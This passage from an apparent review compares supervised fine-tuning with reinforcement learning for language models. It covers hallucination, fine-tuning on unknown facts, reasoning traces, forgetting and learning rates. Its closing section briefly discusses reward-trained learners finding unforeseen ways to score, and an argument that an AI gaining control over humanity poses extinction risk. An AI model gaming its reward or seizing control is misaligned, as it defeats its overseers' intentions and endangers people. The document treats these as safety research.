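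Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument at more length and limited it to questions that the model must answer from memory. It doesn't apply when the user supplies a text to summarise or translate, since the prompt contains everything the answer needs, or when the user asks for a story. If the model is trained to answer a question whose answer it doesn't know, it may memorise that one answer, which does little good or harm, or it may learn the general habit of answering without knowing, which is harmful.

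Goldberg also described the opposite error. Training a model to answer "I don't know" to a question it could have answered teaches it to withhold what it knows. Copying another model's refusals can have this effect, because the two models know different things.

He concluded that truthful answers from memory require reinforcement learning. Invented answers are usually wrong and score badly in that kind of training, which encourages the model to rely on what it knows or to abstain. Readers of his essay raised a good objection. Pretraining also teaches a model new facts, so why should fine-tuning on a new fact teach it to lie instead of teaching it the fact?

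### What InstructGPT's figures measured

Another reader pointed to evidence against the theory from OpenAI itself. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced InstructGPT to the public. In its table of results, OpenAI combined models of all three sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with made-up content (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
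| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The supervised model made things up less than half as often as the one with reinforcement learning. On its face this is the reverse of what Schulman and Goldberg predicted. (The InstructGPT paper gives 21 per cent for the reinforcement-learned model instead of 17.2, but the order is the same.)

The paper also charts these ratings by model size. One reader of Goldberg's essay took the chart to show that the supervised model was ahead only at 175 billion parameters, and by a small margin. That seems inconsistent with the combined gap of 9.4 percentage points. If the supervised model was no better at the two smaller sizes, the gap at the largest must be at least 9.4 points, and about 28 points if each size contributed equally. So the result probably isn't just an effect of model size.

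The choice of task explains it better. Ouyang and colleagues measured made-up content on tasks such as summarising, where the response should contain only information from the prompt. Goldberg had excluded these tasks, so the 7.8 per cent figure is almost no evidence for or against his argument.

TruthfulQA is a more relevant test, because the model must answer from memory. On the paper's automatic scoring with a standard question-and-answer prompt, the supervised models gave true and informative answers about 25 to 27 per cent of the time, whatever their size. Models trained with reinforcement learning did so 52 per cent of the time at 1.3 billion parameters and 75 per cent at 175 billion. Mixing in pretraining data, as OpenAI did for the final InstructGPT, lowered these figures to 29 and 69 per cent. This supports Goldberg's preference for reinforcement learning. However, TruthfulQA's questions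 target common misconceptions, so a wrong answer may be one the model learned from the web rather than one it invented.

Reinforcement learning also made some models abstain much more often. When prompted to answer "I have no comment" if unsure, the 6-billion-parameter model gave true answers 93 per cent of the time, but only 19 per cent of its answers were both true and informative. Models trained this way still sometimes made things up. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest InstructGPT model wrote that "some experts believe" doing so helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened because the training data contained too few questions with false premises.

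### Fine-tuning on new facts

Gekhman and colleagues put the effect of unknown facts to a controlled test. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized pretrained model from Google, and questions built from a database of facts, such as "Where is Paris located?" The first task was to find out which answers the model already knew. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four worked examples, and collected 17 answers per prompt: the model's most probable answer and 16 that it chose at random. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

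- Highly known (24 per cent of questions): the most probable answer was right for all ten prompts.
- Maybe known (23 per cent): it was right for some of them.
- Weakly known (17 per cent): it was never right, but at least one random answer was.
- Unknown (36 per cent): all 170 answers were wrong.

The team fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test used other questions, so the copies had to rely on what they had learned in pretraining. Training ran either for 50 passes through the data, by which time the copies had learned every answer, or only until accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes.

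The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point it had learned most of the known answers and few of the unknown ones, and deleting the unknown questions from the training data made almost no difference. With longer training, they did real damage. The effect is clearest when all the training questions come from one group:

| Training questions | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts after 50 passes |
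|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After 50 training passes over unknown facts, the model got almost half of its best-known facts wrong. The most useful training questions were those it could already answer some of the time. Training on them improved its accuracy on other questions it sometimes answered correctly.

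Gekhman and colleagues summarised the trend as

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U,

where K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. Learning a known fact therefore helps about as much as learning an unknown one hurts. The formula is only approximate. For a model that has learned a training set made up entirely of unknown facts it gives 28.6 per cent, and the measured figure was 25.8. The damage also spread to kinds of question that were missing from the training data. Learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

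These results answer the objection from Goldberg's readers by showing that fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, though it does so slowly and makes the model worse at recalling old ones. It is less clear whether they confirm Schulman's explanation. He predicted that a model would invent answers to questions it *can't* answer, and this experiment mainly shows it failing on questions it *could* answer before. Gekhman and colleagues think the model has learned to answer without using its existing knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites later work that suggests another cause. In that work, a model that had learned a new fact became more likely to produce the words of that answer in unrelated contexts, so new answers may be replacing old ones.

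The experiment used one model and short factual questions. Fifty passes is also far more than the one or two that developers now typically use for instruction tuning. InstructGPT's 16 passes came closer to the range where the damage appeared.

### The default answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested Schulman's prediction more directly by looking at what a model writes when it doesn't know the answer. They hypothesise that during fine-tuning, the model can't link unfamiliar questions to their answers, so it reduces its loss by learning one blind guess that suits all those questions. It would then give the same guess for other unfamiliar questions after training. This is the averaging in the parcel example, except that the fact is now missing from the model's memory.

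They tested this by training two copies of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, on four-option exam questions from MMLU. In the first copy's training set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, the right answers to familiar questions were also spread evenly, but the right answer to an unfamiliar question was always B or C. Both copies did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's answers approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C.

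A second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and three versions of the training data:

| Training answers | Behaviour on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| The correct answer to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | More and more "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" to the same number of questions, chosen at random | "I don't know" about as often as on familiar questions |

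The last row shows that including "I don't know" answers is not enough, because they also have to be paired with the right questions. This matches Gao's claim that a clone copies how often its expert expresses doubt but doesn't learn when to express it.

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning. In one run, a correct answer earned 2 points, while a wrong answer or abstaining lost 3. A blind guess among four options then scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than the −3 for abstaining, and the model learned to guess. In another run, abstaining scored 0. Answering then scores better on average only if 2p − 3(1 − p) > 0, where p is the probability of being right, so p must be above 60 per cent. In that run, the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions.

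Goldberg's conclusion was therefore too strong in one respect. Supervised learning can teach a model to abstain if the demonstrations fit what it knows, and reinforcement learning can teach it to guess if the reward favours guessing. Goldberg doubted that anyone could find out what a model knows. For short questions, sampling the model's answers works quite well. After fine-tuning, PaLM 2-S correctly answered at most 3.2 per cent of the questions that sampling had classed as unknown.

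### Hallucination before fine-tuning

Demonstrations can't be the only cause of hallucination, because GPT-3 made things up before OpenAI trained it on any. Adam Kalai of OpenAI, Santosh Vempala and two colleagues looked for the origin of hallucination in pretraining and in the tests that developers use afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) presents their analysis, which is entirely theoretical.

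They compare writing with an easier task. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half of them false ones picked at random, and use the model to sort them, counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Their theorem states that

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − correction terms.

If the model misclassifies 10 per cent of statements as true or false, at least 20 per cent of what it writes will be false, minus two corrections. The first is for the share of possible statements that are true, which is usually small. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training data as a whole. Pretraining drives the second correction towards zero, so it does little to lower the bound for a well-pretrained model. For facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's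 birthday, the rate of false statements is at least the share of such facts missing from the training data.

A model that always wrote "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but its probabilities would be nothing like those of its training text. Kalai and colleagues describe pretrained models as *calibrated*, meaning that their probabilities are about right, while Gao considered clones badly calibrated. Both can be correct, because Kalai and colleagues are judging the model's probabilities and Gao is judging the sentences it writes. The parcel clone accurately gives Wednesday a probability of 30 per cent, but the sentence it writes expresses no doubt. Pretraining can itself be seen as cloning writers who knew things the model doesn't, and on that view the theorem quantifies Gao's argument.

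Training after pretraining could remove these errors, but Vempala argues that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. He proposes taking points off for mistakes. If a wrong answer costs c points and abstaining costs none, answering pays only when

p > c / (1 + c).

A penalty of 3 points, for example, makes it worthwhile to answer only when the model is more than 75 per cent sure.

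### Fitting the demonstrations to the model

Gekhman and colleagues tried the obvious repair on a training set in which half the facts were unknown. They replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know" and trained the model again. For every 100 test questions, their figures work out as follows:

| Training answers for unknown facts | Length of training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
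|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Stopped early | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| Correct answers | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

The change removed more than half the mistakes and most of the damage from long training. But up to seven right answers in every hundred were also lost, so the more honest model would rank lower on an ordinary test. A penalty of just a fifth of a point per mistake would reverse the ranking, which is good evidence for Vempala's complaint about grading.

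Another option is to remove from the demonstrations any facts the model doesn't know. This avoided most of the harm from long training, but it leaves the model with no examples of how to admit ignorance. Meta similarly chose instruction-tuning examples for Llama 3 in 2024 to agree with what the model had learned in pretraining. Developers can also let the pretrained model write the demonstrations. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment that compared demonstrations a model wrote on its own with ones it wrote using retrieved documents. Training on the ones written with documents produced a less accurate model, although they were better informed.

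This is harder for long answers, which usually mix known and unknown facts. Someone would have to rewrite each demonstration to leave out only the parts the model doesn't know. Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, with a reward of 2 points for every true statement and a penalty of 3 for every false one. Checking each statement against reference documents was too slow to do throughout training, so they trained a reward model to predict the score.

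The reward model was also affected by a mismatch in knowledge. When it was trained on answers written by GPT-3.5, a more knowledgeable model, some of its examples gave high scores to true statements that it had no way to verify. It then gave high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. Kang and colleagues fixed this by training it on answers from Llama 2 7B, the model it was built on. Llama 2 7B is usually wrong when it writes about something unfamiliar, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

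In tests on short biographies and on plots of books and films, reinforcement learning with a cautious reward model produced at least as many true statements as supervised fine-tuning and significantly fewer false ones. It also produced far fewer false statements than reinforcement learning with the original reward model. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old television puppet show, the supervised model described a furry yellow dog who belongs to a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious reward wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

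More recent work on choosing an expert is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a student forgot less when it learned from an improved copy of itself than when it learned from DeepSeek. They weren't studying factual knowledge, and the two teachers also differed in style, so a mismatch in knowledge may be only part of the reason.

Matching demonstrations to what a model knows takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million sampled answers to classify their questions for one model. Because an answer that teaches one model to use what it knows may teach another to guess, a developer would have to repeat the work for every new pretrained model.

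## Does cloning teach skills, or only the manner of an answer?

In 2025, several groups used demonstrations to make models far better at competition mathematics, which is hard to describe as a change of manner. Two papers from 2023 had argued for something close to the idea that demonstrations only teach a model how an answer should look, and for a while this was a common view of instruction tuning. One reason to hold it is that demonstrations are a poor way to add facts to a model, since fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts works slowly and damages the model's recall of others.

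### Two claims from 2023

In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. In 43 per cent of comparisons on 300 new prompts, people judged the model's responses to be at least as good as GPT-4's. In a smaller model, doubling the number of examples did not improve the responses, but more varied prompts and better-written answers did.

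Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. Shen and colleagues still relied on it in 2026 when they argued that most fine-tuning tokens are redundant.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the models did little or no better than their pretrained versions on tests of factual knowledge and other abilities that the copied answers hardly covered. They had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout but not its accuracy. Adding more imitation data barely improved the models, but starting from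 a larger pretrained model helped. Imitation also worked better when the training examples focused on the task being tested.

This also weakens LIMA's evidence, which came from people's preferences. If raters reward a good manner, comparisons based on their ratings will tend to suggest that manner is all a model needs.

### Copying the working

DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In 2025 DeepSeek used SFT alone to train six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Two other groups used far fewer examples. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) used 1,000 problems with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models, and *LIMO* (Ye et al., 2025) used 817.

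| Model after SFT | Demonstrations | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 7B | 800,000 | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 32B | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| s1, 32B | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% |
| LIMO, 32B | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |

The s1 and LIMO models both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which scored 26.7 per cent on AIME in Muennighoff and colleagues' tests. The s1 score includes a technique that makes the model think for longer, without which it scored 50 per cent. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter pretrained model, which reached 47 per cent, well below the model that had copied R1.

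The difference from 2023 lies largely in what the demonstrations contain. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested this by training models on 20,480 mathematics problems in two versions. One version included the teacher's full reasoning trace, and the other had only the tidy solution that followed it. The problems, teacher and final answers were the same. They also made a set of traces from Countdown, the arithmetic game, which contains no competition mathematics at all. The results for Qwen3-14B-Base were:

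| Training data | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Solutions without traces | 17.0% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Solutions with traces | 66.0% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Countdown traces | 41.7% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on tidy solutions mostly improved the manner of the model's answers, much as Zhou and colleagues would have predicted. Training on the traces taught it working habits, such as checking a result and backtracking after a mistake, and some of these carried over from a toy game to competition problems.

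A bare solution has the same defect as the staff's replies about parcels, because it records the expert's conclusion but not its basis. A trace puts the intermediate results into the text, where they become part of the model's state. Each step is then small enough for the model to learn, and may be one it can already do. A trace can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a stranger's birthday, and Gudibande and colleagues were largely testing for facts.

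Even with traces, the model must be able to carry out the steps. When Ye and colleagues trained an older Qwen model of the same size on the LIMO examples, it scored only about 10 per cent on AIME. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that training on the same examples lowered the scores of Llama3-8B-Instruct in all 14 subject areas of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. The drop was 12 per cent in engineering and nearly 1 per cent in mathematics itself. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models copied the length of the traces without reasoning any better.

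How much of the improvement is new ability? Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on worked mathematics solutions and counted how often it solved a problem in one attempt and how often at least once in 100:

| Model | One attempt | At least once in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 48.1% | 62.0% |
| After SFT | 62.4% | 66.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 63.5% | 73.9% |

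SFT added 14 points to the first measure and only 4 to the second, so most of the gain came from the model reliably solving problems it could already solve occasionally. Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish training that makes a model capable of new behaviour from training that reshapes what it already does, and they say SFT can do either. One could defend the superficial alignment hypothesis by saying that traces only bring out abilities from pretraining, but one would then have to count the habit of checking one's own work as "format", and most people would call it a skill.

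### Can a clone beat its expert?

The early pole-balancing experiments showed that a clone can outperform its trainer by following the trainer's most frequent choice. The effect can be larger with many experts. Suppose that 40 per cent of players find the best move in some chess position, and the rest split evenly between four mistakes. A clone that picks each move as often as the players do will be right 40 per cent of the time, but one that always picks the most common move will be right every time in that position.

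Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a transformer on records of online chess games in which no player was rated above 1,000, a modest amateur level. At a low temperature, which concentrates the choice on the most probable moves, the model played at about 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,300 also surpassed those players, but one trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to a lack of diversity among the stronger players, whose mistakes were too similar to average out.

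A model cloned from many experts can outperform them, but only in positions where their most common move is already the right one. To improve the model further, a developer has to find out which attempts succeeded.

### Keeping only the successes

In *rejection sampling*, a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains on the correct ones. In *expert iteration*, the newly trained model makes the next set of attempts, and the cycle repeats. The expert in each round is the current model combined with the filter, and this combination is better than the model alone. Zelikman and colleagues did this in *STaR* (2022) with a 6-billion-parameter model and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the answer and had it write reasoning that led to that answer. It scored 72.5 per cent, compared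 with 60 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning on the answers and 73 per cent for a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger.

The training step is still SFT, but the filter introduces a reward of 1 for each correct response and 0 for each incorrect one.

Suppose the model p solves a problem with probability Z. Keeping only its correct responses gives a new distribution q, where q(y) = p(y) / Z for a correct response y and zero otherwise. If Z is 0.2, each correct response becomes five times as likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, point out that this is the smallest change that makes the model always right, when one measures change by a KL divergence. For any other distribution r that contains only correct responses,

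KL(r, p) = Σ r(y) log [r(y) / p(y)] = KL(r, q) + log(1 / Z).

The last term is the same for every r, and KL(r, q) is zero only when r equals q, so the change is smallest when r equals q. With Z at 0.2, that smallest change is log 5, or about 1.6 nats. Someone else's demonstrations are also correct, but they can be much further from what the model would have written.

The method produces no demonstrations for problems the model never solves, and a filter that checks only the final answer will let through bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. The method also takes many attempts. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated up to 128 responses to each mathematics problem to keep a single correct one.

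### Imitation written as reinforcement learning

There is a closer link between the two kinds of training, which holds even for ordinary demonstrations. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected reward of the model's own responses,

J = Σ π_θ(y | x) r(y), summed over all possible responses y.

Write ∇ for the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases a quantity fastest. Since ∇π equals π∇log π, the direction that improves J is

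∇J = Σ π_θ(y | x) r(y) ∇log π_θ(y | x).

This is the *policy gradient*. Now choose an odd reward. The demonstrated response y* earns 1 / π_θ(y* | x), which we hold fixed while working out the update, and every other response earns nothing. All the terms of the sum disappear except the one for y*, where the probability cancels, leaving

∇J = ∇log π_θ(y* | x).

That is the direction of an SFT update, so SFT is a policy gradient in which the reward for reproducing the demonstration is 1 divided by the model's probability of producing it. In the earlier example, the model gave the response "Canberra", with its full stop and end marker, a probability of 0.36, so the reward was 2.8. For a response with a probability of one in a million, the reward would be a million.

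The division lets the model learn from demonstrations that it would almost never write itself. If the reward were 1, a demonstration with a probability of one in a million would have almost no influence, just as reinforcement learning from scratch failed on Ranzato and colleagues' captioning and translation tasks. But the division also means that SFT makes the largest updates where the demonstration is least like the model's own behaviour.

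### Dynamic fine-tuning

Yongliang Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, treat the division by the response's probability as a fault. They argue that it gives improbable responses very large rewards, which make training unstable and lead the model to memorise particular wording. Their remedy, *dynamic fine-tuning* (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token. They apply it token by token because the probability of a whole response is usually too small to be useful.

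As in the Canberra example, an SFT step raises the score of a demonstrated token with probability p in proportion to 1 − p. A DFT step raises it in proportion to p(1 − p):

| Current probability of the demonstrated token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The instability argument needs some care, because the table also shows that the push under SFT is never more than 1, however improbable the token. The huge reward and the tiny probability always cancel. DFT shifts training towards tokens that are already reasonably probable under the model and nearly ignores the improbable ones.

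Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath, a large public collection. DFT raised the model's average score on five mathematics tests by about 16 points, while SFT raised it by only two or three. Some of this contrast may be due to the data, since a method that discounts surprising tokens should look good when many of those tokens are not worth learning. Ren and colleagues found that ordinary SFT on NuminaMath solutions lowered Qwen3-14B-Base's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 37.5 to 20.4 per cent and did not improve its mathematics, while training on verified traces improved both.

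*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Gaotang Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several training objectives, including DFT's. Objectives that discount improbable tokens did better in areas the model knew well from pretraining, such as mathematics, while the standard loss did better in areas it knew poorly, where an improbable token is often what the model has to learn.

### Does SFT memorise?

The title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became a slogan in the field. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which handles both text and images, on two tasks, then changed one rule in each for the test. In the first task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model navigated city streets, using compass directions in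 training and directions such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt stated the new rule in both tests.

| Task, under the new rule | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in words | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown in a picture | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Streets described in words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Streets shown in pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

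The figures for streets are the share of individual steps that were correct. The models trained by reinforcement learning had some SFT first, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to make the format of their output consistent enough to reward.

The model may have kept its skill despite the fall from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent. If it goes on answering "north" when the task requires "left", it will get every step wrong, even if it can work out the route. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) showed that something like this was happening in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In one Sokoban test, they prompted the model to answer with the numbers 1 to 4 instead of "up", "down", "left" and "right", and its score fell from 98 per cent to zero. When they kept the new prompt but marked the answers by the old rule,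 the model scored 93 per cent. It could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instruction, which had never varied in training.

Lin and colleagues therefore gave the moves different names in every training example. They also tried adding reasoning traces. With Qwen2.5-7B, the success rates were:

| Training | Sokoban as trained | Sokoban, moves renamed as numbers | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards as trained | Cards under Chu and colleagues' new rule |
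|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 6% |
| SFT, varied instructions | 91% | 89% | 9% | 78% | 7% |
| SFT, reasoning traces | 100% | 80% | 28% | 95% | 86% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 98% | 40% | 96% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 93% | 80% |

Varied instructions solved the problem in Sokoban. They did not resolve the failures in the earlier study, although Lin and colleagues say they did. In the last column of their own results, varied instructions alone left the model at 7 per cent under the rule that Chu and colleagues had used, and only the traces helped. The traces came from a Qwen3-8B model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning on the same tasks. So SFT could pass on a general method, but reinforcement learning had helped to find it.

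Hou and colleagues found the same on a broader range of tests. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which raised its average score on twelve tests of general reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct response per problem did worse. But reinforcement learning had used eight responses per problem, so they gave SFT more data, mostly written by the reinforcement-learned model. SFT did nearly as well with 39,000 correct responses, and equally well when they added 98,000 *incorrect* ones. Replacing a tenth of the data with responses from a larger model put SFT slightly ahead.

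Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers help because they contain many correct steps. Their detailed scores also raise doubt about what the tests measured. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, guessing would score about 10 per cent. The untrained model scored 9.2 per cent, and one of the SFT models scored 1.1. A score that far below chance suggests that the model was failing to give its answer in a form the marking program could read. Some of the gap in "general reasoning" may therefore have come from how the models presented their answers.

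The length of training also matters. When Ren and colleagues trained on mathematics traces for a single pass, they found the familiar result of much better mathematics and little or no gain elsewhere. As training continued, performance on science, programming and instruction-following first fell and then recovered, and after eight passes it was higher than at the start. Repeating examples worked better than adding new ones. With the same number of updates, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 61.7 per cent on AIME, compared with 48 per cent for one pass over 20,000. Very aggressive schedules of 16 passes eventually made everything worse.

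Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fails to generalise in some settings. *MEM1* (2025) describes an agent that answers several questions in one session. The paper compares a version trained by SFT on sessions of one to three questions with a version trained by reinforcement learning (RL) on sessions of two. With four questions, the SFT version answered an average of 0.63 correctly and the RL version 1.12. With six, the averages were 0.09 and 1.63, and with sixteen the SFT version answered none correctly. Nobody has reported whether SFT on more varied sessions would have fixed this.

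### What the model forgets

Learning a task can also damage a model's existing abilities, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. In Khan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the model's score on a set of school science questions fell from 66.9 to 45.2 per cent. They blame training that continues after validation loss has begun to rise. But two-thirds of the fall came before that point, so early stopping would have prevented only a third of it.

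Shenfeld and colleagues compared forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. With reinforcement learning, the models learned the new task and kept nearly all their old abilities. With SFT, each improvement on the new task came with a loss of older skills, most of all in mathematics.

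To find out why, they built a miniature version with pictures of handwritten digits. A small network had to name any digit of the same parity as the one in the picture, so for a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. The SFT labels used one arbitrary choice among the correct answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded any of them, so the network could keep the answers it already tended to give. The network had also learned to recognise pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting by how much of that ability it lost.

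The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers *on the new task* had moved from the original model's. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the forward KL, with the original model in the teacher's place. A simple curve based on this measure accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the miniature task and 71 per cent in the language models. Measures of change in the network's weights accounted for at most 58 per cent in the miniature task.

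On this account, forgetting depends on which correct answers the model learns to give. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this by calculating which correct labels required the smallest shift. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and SFT on the answers of a model trained by reinforcement learning caused about as much as reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, the model forgot little when trained only on its own correct answers, freshly sampled at each step. Penalising wrong answers from another model did not reduce forgetting. Their evidence is therefore more against copying a distant expert than against SFT itself. Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2026 from their realisable experts.

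### The learning rate

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, and considers whether a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, would help. In its experiments, SFT usually needed a high rate to do well on the new task. A low rate reduced forgetting but never reached the same score, even with more passes over the training data.

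Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute this. They repeated the experiment where *Retaining by Doing* found the worst forgetting, which trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on MMLU. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched reinforcement learning on MMLU with essentially no loss on other tasks. Smaller batches allow more updates in each pass through the data, which makes up for the smaller steps. In another experiment, with a Qwen model learning to use tools, the gentler settings lowered the score on the new task by 1 point and reduced the loss on the old tasks by 9 points.

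They suggest that SFT got its bad reputation because researchers choose settings by the score on the new task alone. In chemistry, choosing that way gained 2.2 extra points and lost a further 7.1 points of older abilities. When they instead chose the settings with the best sum of old and new scores, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave these results:

| New task | Method | Gain on the new task | Loss on older abilities |
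|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry | On-policy self-distillation | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Using tools | SFT | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Using tools | On-policy self-distillation | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| US bar exam | On-policy self-distillation | 26.7 | 5.4 |

In self-distillation, the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student that can see the demonstration in its prompt. It was clearly better than SFT only for the bar exam. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of no more than 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points on the exam and self-distillation gained 18.5. Self-distillation was also less sensitive to the settings, which matters to developers who can't try many. Joshi and colleagues found no warning sign of forgetting in the training loss or the size of the weight changes, so developers have to test old abilities directly. Testing three of the nine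 groups of abilities was enough to pick the same settings as testing all nine.

These results conflict with those of Shenfeld and colleagues, who also varied the settings but still found SFT worse in chemistry and tool use. Their model was less than half the size, and Joshi and colleagues compared SFT directly with reinforcement learning in very few cases, so it isn't clear which difference matters. The KL explanation may hold either way, since gentler training would normally change a model less.

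Joshi and colleagues found most of the loss in tests where the model has to write something, such as code, a worked solution or a reply that follows a list of instructions. Scores on multiple-choice questions, which they marked without asking the model to write anything, stayed comparatively stable. The model may therefore still have some of the knowledge it seems to have forgotten, but no longer put it into a usable answer. They propose testing the same abilities in both forms to distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge the model fails to express.

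## Is a model that imitates people safer than one that pursues a reward?

If cloning makes a model act as its expert would, a developer might hope to get a safe model by choosing a safe expert. Training on a reward is less predictable, because a learner may find ways to score that nobody foresaw. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) recalls a simulated humanoid that researchers rewarded for walking and that learned a crazy way of moving. A more capable learner can find stranger ways to score. A good imitator, by contrast, does not take actions that its expert would be very unlikely to take, no matter how well they would score.

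Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply this argument to human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would allow extinction if they had such control. A model that gained control and allowed extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, but training pushes models to be indistinguishable from people. Cohen and Hutter therefore want regulators to treat imitators differently from systems that plan far ahead to earn a reward, which they consider much more dangerous.

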